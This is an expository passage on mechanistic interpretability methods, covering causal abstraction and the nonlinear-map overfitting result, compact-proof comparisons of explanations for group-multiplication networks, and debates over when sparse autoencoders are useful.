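Causal abstraction is the theory behind many of these experiments. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as a corresponding change in the network. To find the corresponding change, researchers train an invertible map φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back with the inverse of φ, and check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

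The choice of map is also a choice of unit. If φ leaves the activations alone, the units are neurons. If φ is a rotation, they are directions or flat subspaces, and if φ is nonlinear, they can be curved. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that when φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem makes a few further assumptions:

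- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always give a layer different activations.
- Some activation of each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, this works because a swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no real input would. An unrestricted map can convert that combination back into any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then works as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, so we learn nothing about the network from its success. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

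Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. Using sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, they looked in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for an algorithm that picks the answer based on the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map could align this algorithm with the two smallest models, although they never learn the task. It could also align the algorithm perfectly with untrained models, whose weights were random. With rotations, the alignment was close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved during training in much the same way as the model's accuracy.

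Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the rotations found the real units, but say they can't justify it formally. The rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself did, so even rotations may learn part of the answer.

Testing on new data helps detect whether a learned map has memorised answers. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences, which is consistent with memorisation. In other experiments the learned maps did generalise to new inputs, and nobody has yet explained when this happens.

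Researchers therefore have to limit the map's complexity, and that limit is a simplicity assumption. They could count the bits needed to specify the map and list its errors, as in a two-part code. Researchers have already tried something similar with probes, the small classifiers that look for a property in a network's activations. But the count would depend on the code for maps, and a code that describes rotations in few bits favours directions as units before any data are considered. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly.

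### Two accounts of group multiplication

The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi started from concern networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings and is trained to output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), recreated the set-up exactly and reached a different conclusion. On their account, a neuron treats reorderings in the same block alike, where a typical block contains every reordering that moves a particular object to a particular place. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the right answer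 is in its block, and otherwise the neuron raises the scores of answers outside that block.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated those interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results again favored the account. They conclude that interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for one.

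Wu and colleagues also found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. The network learns a small set of vectors, and every reordering only rearranges the vectors within that set. In the most common case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 in all. Neurons built this way have both properties that the earlier teams reported.

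To compare the accounts, they used compact proofs, the method mentioned earlier that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The simplest proof tries all 14,400 pairs of inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but makes no use of any explanation. A proof based on an explanation has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and work out the margin by which it scores the right answer above every other answer.
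2. Work out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
3. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the idealised network gives the right answer a 5-point lead and the real scores can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could change it by 6, the proof would not guarantee a right answer for that pair. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network has the same lead on every pair, so they need to check only one. The proof's length is proportional to the time a computer takes to carry it out.

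They tried this on 100 trained networks:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Blocks of reorderings | 0% | not reported |
| Sets of shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% figure averages two very different groups. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. Inspection showed that many of the networks with failed proofs departed from the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. Excluding the networks with known departures raised the average to 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore helped identify networks that nobody yet understood, even though all 100 had both properties from the earlier accounts.

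This comparison doesn't depend on the units in which an explanation is written, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, since trying every pair gives a better guarantee and the explanation gives a faster proof. A guarantee of zero is also weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to translate the explanation into a proof by hand. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the block account may have been too pessimistic. The method also doesn't propose units, since people had to find the shuffled vectors first.

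The new account also explained why networks learn some matrices more often than others. Two of the options are four-dimensional, so they are equally simple by dimension count, but networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest set of shuffled vectors has five members for the common one and ten for the rare one, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the options, the order of frequency matches the order of set size rather than dimension. Here a simplicity measure helped to predict what networks would learn, but only after researchers had found the right things to count.

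### Choosing units by task

All these tests are meant to establish which account of a network is correct. A pragmatic alternative is to ask which units help with a particular job. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this position to Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by how well they do on those tasks. Reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability scores would no longer count as measures of progress.

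By that standard, SAEs have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think the results depend on whether the researcher already knows which concept matters. When the concept is known, simpler methods often do better:

- Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's own activations, even when data were scarce or labels unreliable.
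- A different Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected them better than SAEs did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model's answers include a given concept.

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from, so a classifier that uses the activations directly starts with an advantage.

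SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Movva and colleagues used them to find which properties of news headlines predict readership. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and people found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions confirmed this.

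Unreliable latents also do less harm when they are used to generate hypotheses. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can test this by labeling the headlines directly. If a latent is instead used to detect protests and misses half of them, no later step corrects the error.

The distinction is useful, though Peng and colleagues mention newer work in which SAEs also do well with known concepts. The two successes also support different claims. The headline study used an SAE to learn about headlines, so its results would be just as valuable if the language model never used those latents. The rhyming study's claim was about the model itself, so it needed interventions as evidence.

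For some tasks, the choice of units makes no difference. Joshi and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. In the two-neuron layer, the neurons and the diagonals work equally well, because the classifier's weights can compensate for the change of basis. Steering a model requires the right subspace, but not necessarily the right directions within it, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. The pragmatic position therefore makes some disputes about units unnecessary, but the choice still matters for the most precise interventions.

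### What usefulness leaves open

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out other explanations of the model's internals that would also succeed on that task but fail where it matters. For example, if adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful requests, the direction is useful for controlling the model. But it may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and either could make it fail on new kinds of request. SAE-based classifiers have failed in this way when the data changed.

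This objection doesn't refute the pragmatic position, because someone who cares about new kinds of request can include them in the test. But nobody can test every situation in advance, and knowing how the network computes its answer would help predict which untested situations are dangerous. Researchers also tend to describe useful ways of controlling a network as discoveries about its mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

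*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* addresses this kind of gap with explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from results. One rule is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against neighbouring levels of description. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to some property should check whether the rest of the layer carries that property without the neuron. If the researcher instead finds a pattern across many neurons, they should check whether a few of those neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

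Under further rules, showing that a layer contains information does not show that the network uses it, and showing that a component affects the output does not show that it does the job its label suggests. The paper's example comes from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a bird from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came largely from the disturbance to other regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

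The last rule is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models, and to reconsider the unit accordingly. The paper cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual SAE latents changed between training runs while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. By this rule, the subspaces would be better candidates for units than the latents. The rules don't specify how much stability is enough, or what to do when a less stable unit predicts the effects of interventions better.
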